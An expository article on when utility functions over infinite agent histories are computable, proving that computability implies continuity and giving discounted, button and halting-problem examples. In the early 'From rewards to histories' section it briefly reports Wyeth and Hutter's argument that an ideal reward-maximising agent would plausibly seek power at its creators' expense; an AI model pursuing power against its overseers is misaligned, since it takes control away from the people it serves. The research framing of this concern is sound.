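# Computable utility functions on infinite sequences: what computability means and when it implies continuity

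## Utility over whole histories, and what it means for two histories to be close

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a rational agent acts to maximize the expected value of that number. The outcome might be a sum of money for an agent that acts once, but for an agent that keeps acting and observing with no fixed last step, it is the infinite record of everything the agent did and saw. Researchers call this record a history and define the utility function as a map from infinite histories to real numbers.

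No program can read an infinite history to its end, so the idea of computing its utility needs a definition. Under the standard one, a utility function is computable if a program can approximate the utility of any history, to any accuracy, after reading finitely many symbols. Every such function is continuous, which means roughly that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Proving this requires exact meanings for "long enough" and "nearly", which come from a small part of topology, the mathematics of closeness.

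### From rewards to histories

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, usually scores individual steps rather than whole histories. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, often counting later rewards for less. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, quote Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described this way.

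Many researchers have wanted objectives more general than plain reward sums. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) collect several in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. One is the reward machine, a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far, so that the same event can earn different rewards depending on what came before it. Others are based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent reaches the goal at some time and never enters the fire". To cover all of these, Yang and colleagues define an objective as a function that takes an infinite path of states and actions and returns one score.

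Wyeth and Hutter have a different motive. They work on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which maximises its rewards while weighing every computable environment it might be in. They argue that such an agent would plausibly seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. They therefore want a version of the model in which someone can write the utility function directly, without a reward signal.

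An agent might also care about things it never sees, such as the number of paperclips in the observable universe or the number of people with malaria (Kosoy 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*). The symbols in the sequence then have to record the state of the world, not just the agent's observations. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) describes, and argues against, a view on which the utility function takes a complete description of the world as an infinite string of bits, each giving the truth value of one basic statement. The topology is the same in all these cases because it only requires an infinite sequence of symbols.

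The usual way to write such a function is

U: (A × O)^ω → [0,1].

A is the set of actions, O is the set of observations, and A × O is the set of action-observation pairs. The superscript ω denotes infinite sequences of these pairs. Each pair is a symbol, and the set of symbols is called the alphabet, so 4 actions and 10 observations give an alphabet of 40 symbols. The alphabet is finite unless stated otherwise, and positions in a history are numbered from 0. Most of the examples use the alphabet {0, 1}, which is enough to show the main ideas.

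The range [0,1] looks like a harmless convention, and for bounded utilities it is one. If the worst outcome has utility −10 and the best has 10, adding 10 and dividing by 20 puts everything between 0 and 1 without changing which gambles the agent prefers. Unbounded utilities are another matter. Yang and colleagues admit only bounded objectives, so that the expected score exists and is finite. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, shows how badly things can go otherwise: if the agent's hypotheses about its environment include all computable functions and its utility is unbounded, then the expected utility of every policy is undefined. (The proof needs some further assumptions, one of which de Blanc himself calls perhaps not so plausible.)

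### Cylinders and distance

After n steps, an agent has seen only the first n symbols of its history. The set of all histories that begin with a given finite string is called a cylinder. For example, the cylinder of 01 contains 010000…, 010101…, 011111… and uncountably many others. So the agent knows that its history lies in the cylinder of the symbols seen so far, and each new symbol narrows this to a smaller cylinder inside the previous one.

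The product topology is the notion of closeness built from the cylinders. A set of histories is open in this topology if every history in the set has a finite initial part that already guarantees membership. Suppose the alphabet is {0, 1} and 1 means "the agent presses the button at this step". The set of histories in which the agent presses the button at some time is open, because once a 1 has appeared, later symbols cannot change that. The set of histories in which the agent never presses it contains only 0000… and is not open, because a 1 could still follow any finite run of zeros. The topology is called "product" because the set of histories is a product of copies of the alphabet, one for each step. Wyeth and Hutter call the set of histories with this topology Cantor space.

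One can also express this closeness as a number. Yang and colleagues use the standard distance, which is 2^(−L), where L is the length of the longest initial part that the two histories have in common. Take

x = 01101001…
y = 01101110…

Both begin with 01101 and differ at the next symbol, so L = 5 and the distance is 2^(−5), or 1/32. Identical histories have distance 0. Two histories lie within 2^(−n) of each other exactly when they share their first n symbols, so the histories within 2^(−n) of a given history form the cylinder defined by its first n symbols.

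This distance depends only on where two histories first disagree. If they differ at position 0 and agree everywhere after that, their distance is 1, the largest possible. If they agree on the first 20 symbols and differ everywhere after that, their distance is about one in a million. This is an odd measure of how similar two lives are, but it suits someone who reads the sequences from the left and must stop after finitely many symbols.

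### Continuity, and the two running examples

A utility function U is continuous if, for every history h and every error e above 0, there is a length n such that every history that shares the first n symbols of h has a utility within e of U(h). Wyeth and Hutter state the same condition using the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound of the utilities of all histories that share those first n symbols. As n grows, the upper bound never rises and the lower bound never falls. U is continuous at h exactly when both bounds converge to U(h).

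The length n may depend on the history as well as on the error. If, for each error, one length works for all histories, then U is uniformly continuous. Yang and colleagues call that length a horizon.

The first running example is the discounted utility. At each step t the agent gets a reward r_t between 0 and 1, which depends only on the history up to and including that step, and

U(h) = (1 − g) × (r_0 + g·r_1 + g²·r_2 + …)

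for some fixed discount factor g between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − g) keeps the total between 0 and 1. Suppose two histories share their first n symbols. Then they have the same rewards at steps 0 to n − 1, and the most that the remaining steps can contribute is (1 − g) × (g^n + g^(n+1) + …), which is exactly g^n. So the two utilities differ by at most g^n, whichever histories they are. With g = 0.9, the first 44 symbols fix the utility to within 0.01. With g = 0.99 it takes 459. The discounted utility is uniformly continuous, and one can read its horizon straight off the formula.

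The second is the button utility, where U(h) = 1 if the agent presses a button at some time in the history h, and U(h) = 0 if it never does. Demski uses it with payoffs of 10 and −10. On any given day, the agent can put off the press until tomorrow without losing utility, but if it puts it off forever, it gets the bad payoff.

Continuity fails along a sequence of histories in which the agent presses the button once, at a later step in each successive history. For these histories, the table gives the button utility and a discounted utility with g = 1/2 and a reward of 1 at the step of the press.

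| History | Distance from 0000… | Button utility | Discounted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000000000000… | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0100000000000… | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0010000000000… | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 0000000001000… | 1/512 | 1 | 1/1024 |
| 0000000000000… | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the histories approach 0000…, the discounted utility shrinks towards 0 along with the distance. The button utility is 1 for each of these histories but 0 at the limit. After any number of zeros, the highest button utility still possible is 1 and the lowest is 0, so the gap between the two bounds never narrows. This makes the button utility discontinuous, even though 0000… is the only binary history where continuity fails. In any history that contains a 1, the initial part up to that 1 settles the utility.

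The button example appeared earlier in this literature as the "procrastination paradox". *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) writes up a theorem about an infinite chain of formal theories, each of which proves that the next one is sound. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* replaces the theories with agents. Each agent has to press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will, and all of them can consistently be certain of this while none ever presses it. The post relays a suggestion from Benja Fallenstein, one of the researchers behind the theorem, to allow only utility functions that are continuous in the agents' actions, so that a sufficiently late action has only a small effect on the utility.

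That restriction is substantive. If utility is continuous at the history in which a wonderful civilisation lasts indefinitely, there must be some time t such that lasting t steps and then dying is almost as good. In the discussion of the post, one participant wondered whether any such t exists.

### What compactness gives

When the alphabet is finite, every continuous utility function is uniformly continuous, because the space of histories is compact. Compactness here means that if we choose a finite initial segment of each history, with lengths that can vary from one history to another, we can keep just finitely many of these segments and every history will still begin with one of them.

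Suppose, for contradiction, that no finite collection of the chosen strings catches every history. Then for at least one first symbol, no finite collection catches every history that begins with it. Otherwise, since there are only finitely many possible first symbols, we could pool their finite collections into one that catches every history. The same reasoning gives a second symbol, then a third, and so on, and together these symbols form a history. One of the chosen strings is an initial part of this history, and that string alone catches every history that begins with it, which contradicts our choosing the symbols so that no finite collection would be enough at any stage.

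If U is continuous, then for any error e > 0, every history has an initial string that determines the utility to within e/2. By compactness, finitely many of these strings cover all histories. If the longest has length H, then two histories that share their first H symbols both begin with the same one of these strings, so their utilities are within e/2 of the same number, and hence within e of each other. The same horizon H works for all histories, which is the Heine–Cantor theorem. Compactness also ensures that a continuous utility function attains its highest value at some history.

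With an infinite alphabet all this can fail. Let the symbols be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let the first symbol k act as a pointer. The utility is 1 if the symbol at position k + 1 is 0, and 0 otherwise. The first k + 2 symbols fix this utility exactly, so it is continuous, but k can be arbitrarily large, so no single horizon works for every sequence. Yang and colleagues state that the space is compact for their objectives in general, which is slightly too broad. It is compact for their environments, which have finitely many states and actions, but not for their own example of a discounted sum over arbitrary rational rewards, where a single huge reward late in the sequence can outweigh everything before it.

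### A machine with an infinite input tape

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a running program. It has a finite table of instructions and a head that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols, and it may or may not halt. An ordinary Turing machine starts from a finite input, but a history is infinite, so we give the machine a second, infinitely long tape with the history written on it, one symbol per cell, starting at position 0. The machine can read this tape but cannot write on it, and it does its scratch work on the ordinary tape. The history tape is an idealization of a source that supplies the next symbol whenever the program requests one. There is no limit on how far along this tape the machine may go, but it moves at most one cell per step, so after any given number of steps it has read only a finite initial part of the history. If the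 machine halts, it has therefore based its answer on finitely many symbols.

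## What it means for a program to compute a utility

The machine also starts with a rational number e > 0 on its ordinary tape, and the user will accept any error smaller than e. A utility function U is computable if a single program, given any history h and any such e, halts and prints a rational number q with |q − U(h)| < e. Kosoy uses this definition. Demski also uses it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, but argues that a rational agent's utility need not satisfy it.

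The definition puts no limit on running time, so a utility that takes a billion years to approximate to one decimal place is still computable. But the program must halt on every history, including those that no program could generate. An endless record of coin flips is almost certainly such a history.

### Where the definition comes from

The definition belongs to computable analysis, the study of which real numbers and functions of real numbers a program can compute. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace the subject back to Émile Borel. Around 1912 Borel called a number computable if, for any n, we can obtain a rational number within 1/n of it. He had no formal notion of a program, but he specified in a footnote that each operation must take finite time and follow a safe, unambiguous method. He deliberately ignored how long the operations would take in practice.

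Alan Turing supplied the formal notion in 1936. He first defined a computable number by its digits rather than by approximations to it, and corrected this a year later. He also thought that nobody could define computability for functions of an arbitrary real number, because there is no general method of describing one, so he considered only computable inputs. Avigad and Brattka point out that the oracle machine, which Turing invented later, would have removed the obstacle. An oracle machine consults an outside input as needed, no matter how that input arose, so the history tape counts as an oracle.

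In the 1950s, Andrzej Grzegorczyk in Poland and Daniel Lacombe in France developed the theory of computable functions on all real numbers, not just the computable ones. Klaus Weihrauch and Christoph Kreitz later worked out a general account of how to represent infinite objects as sequences that a machine can read. nLab's *computable function (analysis)* describes the resulting framework, called Type Two Theory of Effectivity, in which an algorithm reads a possibly infinite list that specifies the input ever more accurately and writes its output bit by bit in the same way. Utility functions on histories are an easy case because a history is already a sequence of symbols, so only the output, a real number, needs approximating.

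### Why the program prints an approximation

Take binary histories and let each symbol be the reward at its step. With g = 1/2, the discounted utility is

U(h) = r_0/2 + r_1/4 + r_2/8 + …

which is the number whose binary expansion is "0." followed by the history itself. The history 011000… has utility 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Every real number between 0 and 1 is the utility of some history, and there are uncountably many of these numbers but only countably many finite outputs. So no halting program can print the exact utility of every history, even for a utility function as simple as this one.

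We could instead require the program to print the first n digits, as Turing did at first. That would be trivial for this utility, since the program could copy the history, but the requirement fails once we add two such numbers. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) gives the example of adding 0.010101… and 0.001010… in binary, which are 1/3 and 1/6 and sum to exactly 1/2. After the program has read any finite number of digits, the sum could still turn out slightly above 1/2, in which case its first digit is 1, or slightly below, in which case it is 0. Whichever digit the program prints will be wrong for some continuation. If it only has to come within 0.01, it can print 0.5 after reading enough digits and be right for every continuation.

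Turing's 1937 correction dealt with this problem. Avigad and Brattka add that the two definitions agree for any single number. If a program can approximate the number to any accuracy, then some program can print its digits. But no single program can turn approximations into digits for every number.

### Why a program cannot decide whether U(h) is at least 1/2

For the same reason, being able to compute a utility does not mean we can always answer yes-or-no questions about it. In the g = 1/2 example, one such question is whether U(h) ≥ 1/2. If the first symbol is 1, the answer is yes. If the first symbol is 0 and another 0 appears anywhere later, the answer is no. The only other history is 01111…, whose utility is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the answer is yes.

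Suppose a program correctly prints "yes" for 01111… and has read nothing beyond position m when it halts. Now change every symbol after position m to 0. The program reads the same symbols, so it prints "yes" again, but the new history has utility below 1/2. So no program answers the question correctly for every history.

*Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* uses an argument of this kind for the Heaviside function, which jumps between 0 and 1 at a single point of the real line. The argument relies on the fact that equality is hard to confirm. Borel noticed that if two computable numbers are unequal, computing both accurately enough will show it, but that no general method establishes that they are equal. Gordon Rice later proved that no algorithm decides equality for computable real numbers.

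A program can still answer an approximate version of the question. It computes a number q within 0.01 of U(h), then prints "above 0.49" if q ≥ 1/2 and "below 0.51" otherwise. The printed answer is always true. When U(h) is between 0.49 and 0.51, both answers are true, and which one the program prints depends on its details.

Katayama studies a variant of AIXI in which every model of the environment is a program that always halts. The agent can then compute the value of each action to any precision, but it can't always compute which action is best, because an exact comparison of two equal values never ends. He fixes this by setting the least significant bits of the prior probabilities at random, which makes the whole computation halt with probability 1. He notes that in practice people just stop at some precision.

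### Which symbols the program reads

Nothing forces the program to fix in advance which symbols it will read. *Topological conjugations are not constructable* (2013) defines an oracle machine as one that may access arbitrary bits of the sequence during its computation, and that includes choosing the next position in light of what it has read so far. (The word "oracle" suggests supernatural help. *Continuous and monotone machines* (2020) stresses that here the oracle is simply the input, and that these machines are a realistic model of computation.)

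For example, let the first three symbols of a binary history encode a number k from 0 to 7, and let the utility be the symbol at position 3 + k. If the history begins with 101, then k = 5, and the program uses positions 0, 1, 2 and 8. If it begins with 000, the program uses positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program never uses more than four symbols, but no fixed set of four positions works for every history. A machine whose head moves one cell at a time must pass over the cells in between, which takes more time but doesn't change which utilities it can compute.

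The number of symbols the program reads can vary too. Suppose a button utility penalizes delay, so that U(h) = 2^(−n) if the first press is at position n, counting from 0, and U(h) = 0 if the agent never presses. For e = 0.01, the program can stop at the first 1 or after seven 0s, whichever comes sooner. In the history 1000… it reads one symbol and prints 1. If it reads seven 0s, the utility is at most 1/128, which is less than e, so it prints 0 and halts whether or not the agent presses the button later.

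### The discounted utility, worked through

Now take g = 0.9 and e = 0.01, and assume that the rewards are rational numbers that a program can compute from the symbols up to the step in question. Since the steps from n on contribute at most 0.9^n, the program computes powers of 0.9 until one falls below 0.01, which happens at n = 44 (0.9^44 is about 0.0097). It reads the symbols at positions 0 to 43, works out the rewards and prints

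0.1 × (r_0 + 0.9·r_1 + 0.9²·r_2 + … + 0.9^43·r_43).

The true utility is at least this much, and at most 0.0097 more.

If the rewards in those 44 steps alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the program prints about 0.5212. The true utility is 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.5263, if the alternation continues forever. It is exactly the printed number if every later reward is 0, and about 0.5309 if every later reward is 1. The program does not need to determine which case holds.

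A program needs only 38 symbols if it adds half of the largest possible remainder to its sum. The error can then be in either direction, but it is at most 0.9^38/2, or about 0.0091. Without this adjustment, an error below 0.001 takes 66 steps and an error below one in a million takes 132, so each further decimal place takes about 22 more steps. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls the number of steps the "effective horizon" and gives the general formula as the logarithm of e to base g, rounded up.

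### One program for everything

Someone who says "for any error, a program can approximate the utility" could mean several different things, depending on whether the program may change with the history or with the error. Three readings matter here:

- (a) For each history and each e, some program prints a number within e of the utility.
- (b) For each e, some program does this for all histories.
- (c) Some program does this for all histories and all e.

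Every utility function satisfies reading (a). Given a history h and an error e, there is a rational number within e of U(h), and there is a program that ignores its input and prints that number. For the button utility we need only two programs, one that always prints 1 and one that always prints 0. For each history, one of them is exactly right. But to choose the right one, we must already know whether the agent ever presses the button, which is the whole difficulty in computing this utility.

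Under (b), one program must work for all histories, so it must compute its answer from the symbols on the tape. For a finite alphabet, this requirement is equivalent to continuity. But (b) still allows a different program for each e, and those programs can together contain information that no single program could produce.

A constant utility function can satisfy (b) without satisfying (c). List all programs that take no input, numbered from 0, and let c be the sum of 2^(−i−1) over every i for which program i halts. Set U(h) = c for every history h. For each e, there is a rational number within e of c, and some program prints it, so U satisfies (b).

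If U also satisfied condition (c), a program could approximate c to any accuracy, and we could use it to determine whether program i halts. We would run all the programs in parallel, adding up the terms of those that had halted, until the sum was less than 2^(−i−1) short of c. If program i had not halted by then, it never would, because adding its term would make the sum exceed c. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every i, so c is not computable. Ernst Specker published the first construction of this general type in 1949, an increasing computable sequence of rational numbers whose limit is not computable.

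The definition of a computable utility function is (c). It also suits practical use, where a user who wants more accuracy changes e and runs the same program again.

### Closing in from below and above

Much of the literature on AIXI prefers another definition. A utility function U is lower semicomputable if some program, given a history h and a positive integer k, halts and prints an estimate of U(h) that never decreases as k grows and converges to U(h). It is upper semicomputable if some program does the same with estimates that never increase. Wyeth and Hutter call a function "estimable" if it is both. A utility function on histories is estimable exactly when it is computable.

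We first assume that we have both kinds of estimate. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) gives the method for functions of finite inputs, and the same method works here. We compute the lower and upper estimates for k = 1, 2, 3, ... and stop when they differ by less than e, which must happen eventually because both converge to U(h). The utility lies between them, so either estimate is within e of it.

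For the discounted utility with g = 0.9, the lower estimate is the discounted sum of the rewards seen so far, and the upper estimate adds the most the remaining steps could contribute. With rewards that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the estimates are as follows.

| Steps read | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1000 | 0.9100 | 0.8100 |
| 10 | 0.3428 | 0.6915 | 0.3487 |
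| 22 | 0.4745 | 0.5730 | 0.0985 |
| 44 | 0.5212 | 0.5309 | 0.0097 |

Grzegorczyk proved something similar for functions on the real numbers between 0 and 1. Such a function is computable exactly when a program can turn rational intervals around the input into intervals around the output that never grow as the input intervals shrink, and that close in on the true value.

For the converse, suppose one program approximates U(h) to within any e. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get the lower estimates. If q_k is the program's output for e = 1/k, then q_k − 1/k is below U(h) by less than 2/k. These numbers converge to U(h) from below but may move up and down, so at each stage we print the largest one so far. For the upper estimates, we print the smallest value of q_k + 1/k so far.

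The word "computable" has different meanings in different papers. Hutter remarks that what he calls estimable is "often just called computable". Wyeth and colleagues avoid the word for this property because they find it ambiguous. In their paper, a computable function is one whose exact value a program prints. *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes* (2026) calls a function computable when it is both lower and upper semicomputable, and lets the program consult oracles for the infinite parts of its input.

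Estimates from only one side are not enough. For the number c from the halting problem, the sums over the programs that have halted so far are lower estimates that come arbitrarily close to c. But without upper estimates to compare them with, there is no general way to tell how close they are, and so no point at which a program can safely stop and print its answer.

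## Why a program that halts can only compute a continuous utility

Suppose a program that computes the utility function U is run on a history s with an allowed error e, and prints a number q. Because it halts, it reads only finitely many symbols. Let m be the furthest position it reads, and let t be another history that agrees with s at positions 0 to m. If the program is run on t with the same e, the two runs could differ only after it reads a symbol where s and t differ, and it never reaches one. The program may choose where to read next based on the symbols it has already read, but those are the same in both runs, so it makes the same choice. It therefore halts on t at the same step and prints the same number q.

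The program's output q must be accurate for both histories, so |q − U(s)| < e and |q − U(t)| < e, and therefore |U(s) − U(t)| < 2e. For any d > 0, we can run the program on s with e = d/2. Every history that agrees with s up to the furthest position the program reads then has a utility within d of U(s). So U is continuous at s, and because s was arbitrary, U is continuous everywhere.

The unread symbols can change the utility by at most 2e, because the printed number may lie midway between the two utilities, with each up to e away. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives this bound as e, which is too small.

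Suppose a program computes the button utility. Given 0000… and e = 1/2, it must halt after reading finitely many zeros and print some q less than 1/2. If the agent instead first presses the button after the last position read, the program still prints the same q, but q now has to be greater than 1/2, so no such program exists. In *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces*, a survey of computable analysis, Schröder (2020) gives nearly the same function as an example of an uncomputable one. His function returns 000… if the input is all zeros and 111… otherwise.

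Schröder proves the theorem for functions that turn one infinite sequence of natural numbers into another. Instead of a machine, he uses a rule that assigns a finite output string to each finite input string, where a longer input can extend the output but never revise it. Any finite initial part of the output therefore depends only on a finite initial part of the input. According to *A generalization of Markov's approach to the continuity problem* (2023), the first theorem of this kind is probably due to Stefan Banach and Stanisław Mazur in the 1930s, though their notion of a computable function had flaws.

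### One reading depth for every history

The position m depends on the history, but over a finite alphabet a single depth works for all histories. We already know that a continuous utility on such histories is uniformly continuous, but an argument about the program itself also gives a way to find the depth.

Suppose we fix e, write a finite string u on the history tape, leave the rest of the tape blank, and run the program. We call u unfinished if the program tries to read past the end of u. If it does not, it must halt, because otherwise it would run forever on every history that begins with u. Any initial part of an unfinished string is also unfinished, so the unfinished strings form a tree. The empty string is at the root (unless the program reads nothing from the tape), and each string branches into its unfinished one-symbol extensions.

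This tree must be finite. König's lemma states that an infinite tree has an infinite path if each node has only finitely many branches. As in the compactness argument, we build the path one step at a time, always choosing a branch with infinitely many nodes beyond it. If our tree were infinite, this path would be a history h whose initial parts are all unfinished. But the program halts on h after reading up to some position m, so the first m + 1 symbols of h cannot be unfinished.

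Let N(e) be the smallest length at which no unfinished string remains. The program reads at most the first N(e) symbols of any history. Histories that share those symbols get the same output, so their utilities differ by less than 2e.

Take the earlier utility whose binary expansion is the history itself,

U(s) = s_0/2 + s_1/4 + s_2/8 + …

with e = 1/4. One symbol is not quite enough. A first symbol of 0 leaves open every utility from 0 to 1/2, including both ends, and no number is strictly within 1/4 of both ends. Two symbols are enough:

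| First two symbols | Possible utilities | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 01 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 5/8 |
| 11 | 3/4 to 1 | 7/8 |

Each output is within 1/8 of every utility in its row. The unfinished strings are the empty string, 0 and 1, so N(1/4) = 2. The histories 0111… and 1000… both have utility 1/2 but get the outputs 3/8 and 5/8, which are both close enough to be allowed. For this utility the depth grows slowly as the error shrinks. Six symbols give an error below 0.01, and 19 give an error below one in a million.

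Yang and colleagues work out a depth for a less obvious case, geometric linear temporal logic. In this logic, operators such as "eventually" and "always" expire with a fixed probability at each step, and the utility is the probability that the history satisfies the formula. Once all the operators in a formula expire at the same step, later symbols cannot affect whether the history satisfies it. If the expiry probabilities multiply to p, the chance that the operators have not all expired together within H steps is (1 − p)^H, so two histories that share their first H symbols can differ in utility by at most (1 − p)^H.

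If "the agent eventually presses the button" has an expiry probability of 0.1, the first 44 steps determine its utility to within 0.01, as they do for a discounted utility with g = 0.9. A formula with two operators with this expiry probability needs 459 steps, as does a discounted utility with g = 0.99. Adding an expiry probability therefore makes the button utility continuous, but it also makes a late press count for less.

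### Searching for the depth

To find N(e), run the program on every string of length 0, then on every string of length 1, then 2, and so on, and stop at the first length where it halts on all of them. Each run ends in finite time, because the program either halts or tries to read past the end of the string. The tree is finite, so the search ends too. Yang and colleagues give this search as pseudocode, to support their theorem that a computable objective is uniformly continuous with a computable horizon. (Their code asks for slightly the wrong precision. To keep utilities within ε of each other it should ask for approximations to within ε/2, which means passing the logarithm of 2/ε, and it passes the logarithm of ε.)

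This search shows that, for any utility, the depth can be computed from a program that computes that utility. The search would be impractical for a realistic agent. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a depth of 44, the last round alone would cover 40^44 strings, or about 3 × 10^70.

*Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), a post by Martín Escardó on the blog Mathematics and Computation, presents working code that builds on a 1990 program by Ulrich Berger. Given any program that reads a binary sequence and returns an integer, the code finds the smallest n for which the first n symbols always determine the answer. For a constant function, n is 0. For the function that returns the symbol at position 6, counting from 0, n is 7, and finding it took 9.24 seconds on a 2007 laptop. Position 5 took 1.69 seconds and position 4 took 0.30, so each extra symbol multiplied the time by more than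 five.

Escardó then makes the underlying search much faster by constructing only the symbols that the function uses. The improved code finds that the function returning the symbol at position 2^300 differs from the one returning the symbol at position 2^400, and it finishes too quickly for the clock to register any time. The same code can decide whether two integer-valued programs agree on every binary sequence. No program can do this for functions of a single integer, even though there are far fewer integers than binary sequences.

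Escardó's program finds the smallest depth because it can compare integers exactly. No general method finds the smallest horizon for utilities, because they are real numbers. Let U(s) = c × s_0, where c is a computable number between 0 and 1. The smallest horizon for an error e is 0 if c is at most e and 1 if c is larger, and no general method can decide which. We can still find a horizon that works, but not always the smallest. *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* (2009) includes the same caveat in its version of the result, which covers programs that turn binary sequences into binary sequences. N(e) need not be the smallest horizon either, since it depends on the program as well as the utility, and a program might read a thousand symbols but use only two.

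When Joachim Breitner rewrote Escardó's search in Lean, a language that checks mathematical proofs, he had to restrict it to continuous functions, those for which some finite initial part of the sequence determines the answer, to prove that the search halts. *Internal Effectful Forcing in System T* (2025) avoids open-ended search for programs in System T, a small language in which every program halts. It converts the program into a tree of the positions it reads, prunes the tree to binary inputs, and takes the largest position that remains. This conversion is itself a System T program.

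The proof that the general search halts is less informative. It shows that the tree must be finite but gives no advance bound on its size. In constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists must show how to construct it, the step from continuity to uniform continuity needs an extra principle. *Weak König's lemma implies the uniform continuity theorem* (2016) proves that König's lemma for binary trees is enough for functions on the real numbers from 0 to 1. The proof uses the lemma to find a point where the function varies almost as much as it can, then applies continuity there.

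We can assume less by using Brouwer's fan theorem, the contrapositive of König's lemma: if every path eventually leaves the tree, the tree is finite. *Decidable fan theorem and uniform continuity theorem with continuous moduli* (2019) shows that one version of the fan theorem is equivalent to a uniform continuity theorem for real-valued functions on binary sequences. That version covers trees where we can decide whether any given string belongs. The tree of unfinished strings is one of these, because we can check a string by running the program.

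König's lemma proves that the path h exists but doesn't give a program that generates it. If every history had to come from a program, this part of the argument would fail. *Rationally presented metric spaces and complexity* (2025) notes that a function can then be continuous at every computable real number without being uniformly continuous.

### Bounded utilities and finite tables

Over a finite alphabet, every computable utility is bounded. When the program runs with e = 1, it can print at most one number for each string of length N(1), so it has only finitely many possible outputs. If the smallest is a and the largest is b, every value of the utility lies between a − 1 and b + 1. A program can find both bounds, so it can rescale the utility to lie between 0 and 1. The range [0,1] is therefore only a convention for these utilities.

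This excludes the St. Petersburg game, which Demski mentions alongside the button. A coin comes up tails n times before the first heads, and the player receives 2^n. Whatever utility we assign to the history in which heads never comes up, the utility function is unbounded and therefore not computable.

Finite tables also explain why continuity is equivalent to the weaker requirement in which each e may have its own program, as long as that program works for all histories. This requirement implies continuity because the proof of continuity uses the program for only one e at a time.

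Conversely, if U is continuous and the alphabet is finite, then for any e > 0 there is a length H such that histories that share their first H symbols have utilities within e/2 of each other. A finite table can list, for each string of length H, a rational number within e/2 of the utility of one history that begins with that string. A program that contains this table can read H symbols, look up the entry and print a number within e of the utility. Such a table exists for every e, but there may be no single program that generates the tables for all e.

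### What changes with an infinite alphabet

The first proof in this section doesn't depend on the size of the alphabet, so a computable utility is still continuous when the symbols are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. But it need not be bounded. Let U(s) = s_0. The program reads one symbol and prints it, so the reading depth is 1 for every error, and U is even uniformly continuous. U is unbounded because there are infinitely many strings of length 1, and the outputs on them have no maximum.

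There may also be no single reading depth, as in the earlier pointer example, where the first symbol k determines which later symbol sets the utility. A string that begins with k is unfinished until it has k + 2 symbols. The tree of unfinished strings is therefore infinite, but it has no infinite path because the first symbol of each path limits its length. König's lemma doesn't apply because the root has infinitely many branches.

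The lemma only requires finitely many branches at each node, so the alphabet can grow over time. If an agent has two options at the first step, three at the second and so on, one reading depth is still enough for all histories. The search can find this depth as long as a program can list the options at each step.

### Continuous utilities that no program can compute

The converse of the theorem is false. The constant utility c, built from the halting problem, was already a counterexample, but it may look like a technicality, because the only thing missing is one number. Here is a counterexample in which the utility of every history that ends in zeros forever is an ordinary fraction. Number the programs that take no input from 0, let k_n be 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't, and set

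U(s) = k_0·s_0/2 + k_1·s_1/4 + k_2·s_2/8 + …

for binary histories s. Two histories that share their first H symbols differ in utility by at most 2^(−H), so U is uniformly continuous, and we can compute a horizon for it without knowing any of the k_n.

Suppose a program computed U. We could then find out whether program n halts by running the program for U on the history with a 1 at position n and 0 everywhere else, with e = 2^(−n−2). The utility of that history is 2^(−n−1) if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't, so the output would be above 2^(−n−2) if program n halts and below it otherwise. The program for U would therefore let us solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Schröder gives a related example of a single uncomputable number, the sum of 4^(−i) over all i in any set whose membership no program can decide. In our example, the history 1111… has utility c.

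So knowing how far to read isn't enough to compute U. Over the alphabet {0, 1}, U is computable exactly when a program can both find a horizon for each error and approximate the utility of any finite string followed by zeros forever. Such a program can compute U to within e by reading far enough to fix the utility to within e/2, replacing the rest of the history with zeros, and approximating the utility of the result to within e/2. Conversely, a program that computes U can approximate the utility of these strings directly and find a horizon by searching for N(e/2).

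The example above has a computable horizon but fails the second condition, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a history starts with n zeros and a 1, then has j further 1s before the next 0. Let its utility be 2^(−n) if program n halts within j steps, and 0 otherwise. If the 1s go on forever, let the utility be 2^(−n) if program n ever halts, and 0 otherwise. The history 0000… has utility 0. This utility function is continuous because a program that halts does so at some definite step. We can compute the utility of any history that ends in zeros exactly, by running program n for j steps. But from a computable horizon we could compute how long to wait for each program to halt, which would again solve the halting problem.

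### Continuity as computability with an oracle

A program may be unable to compute a continuous utility because it lacks a finite amount of information for each e, which an oracle can supply. Here an oracle is an extra tape that holds one infinite sequence, fixed in advance and the same for every history and every error, although the history tape is also an oracle in one sense. Over a finite alphabet, a utility is continuous exactly when some program can compute it with such an extra tape.

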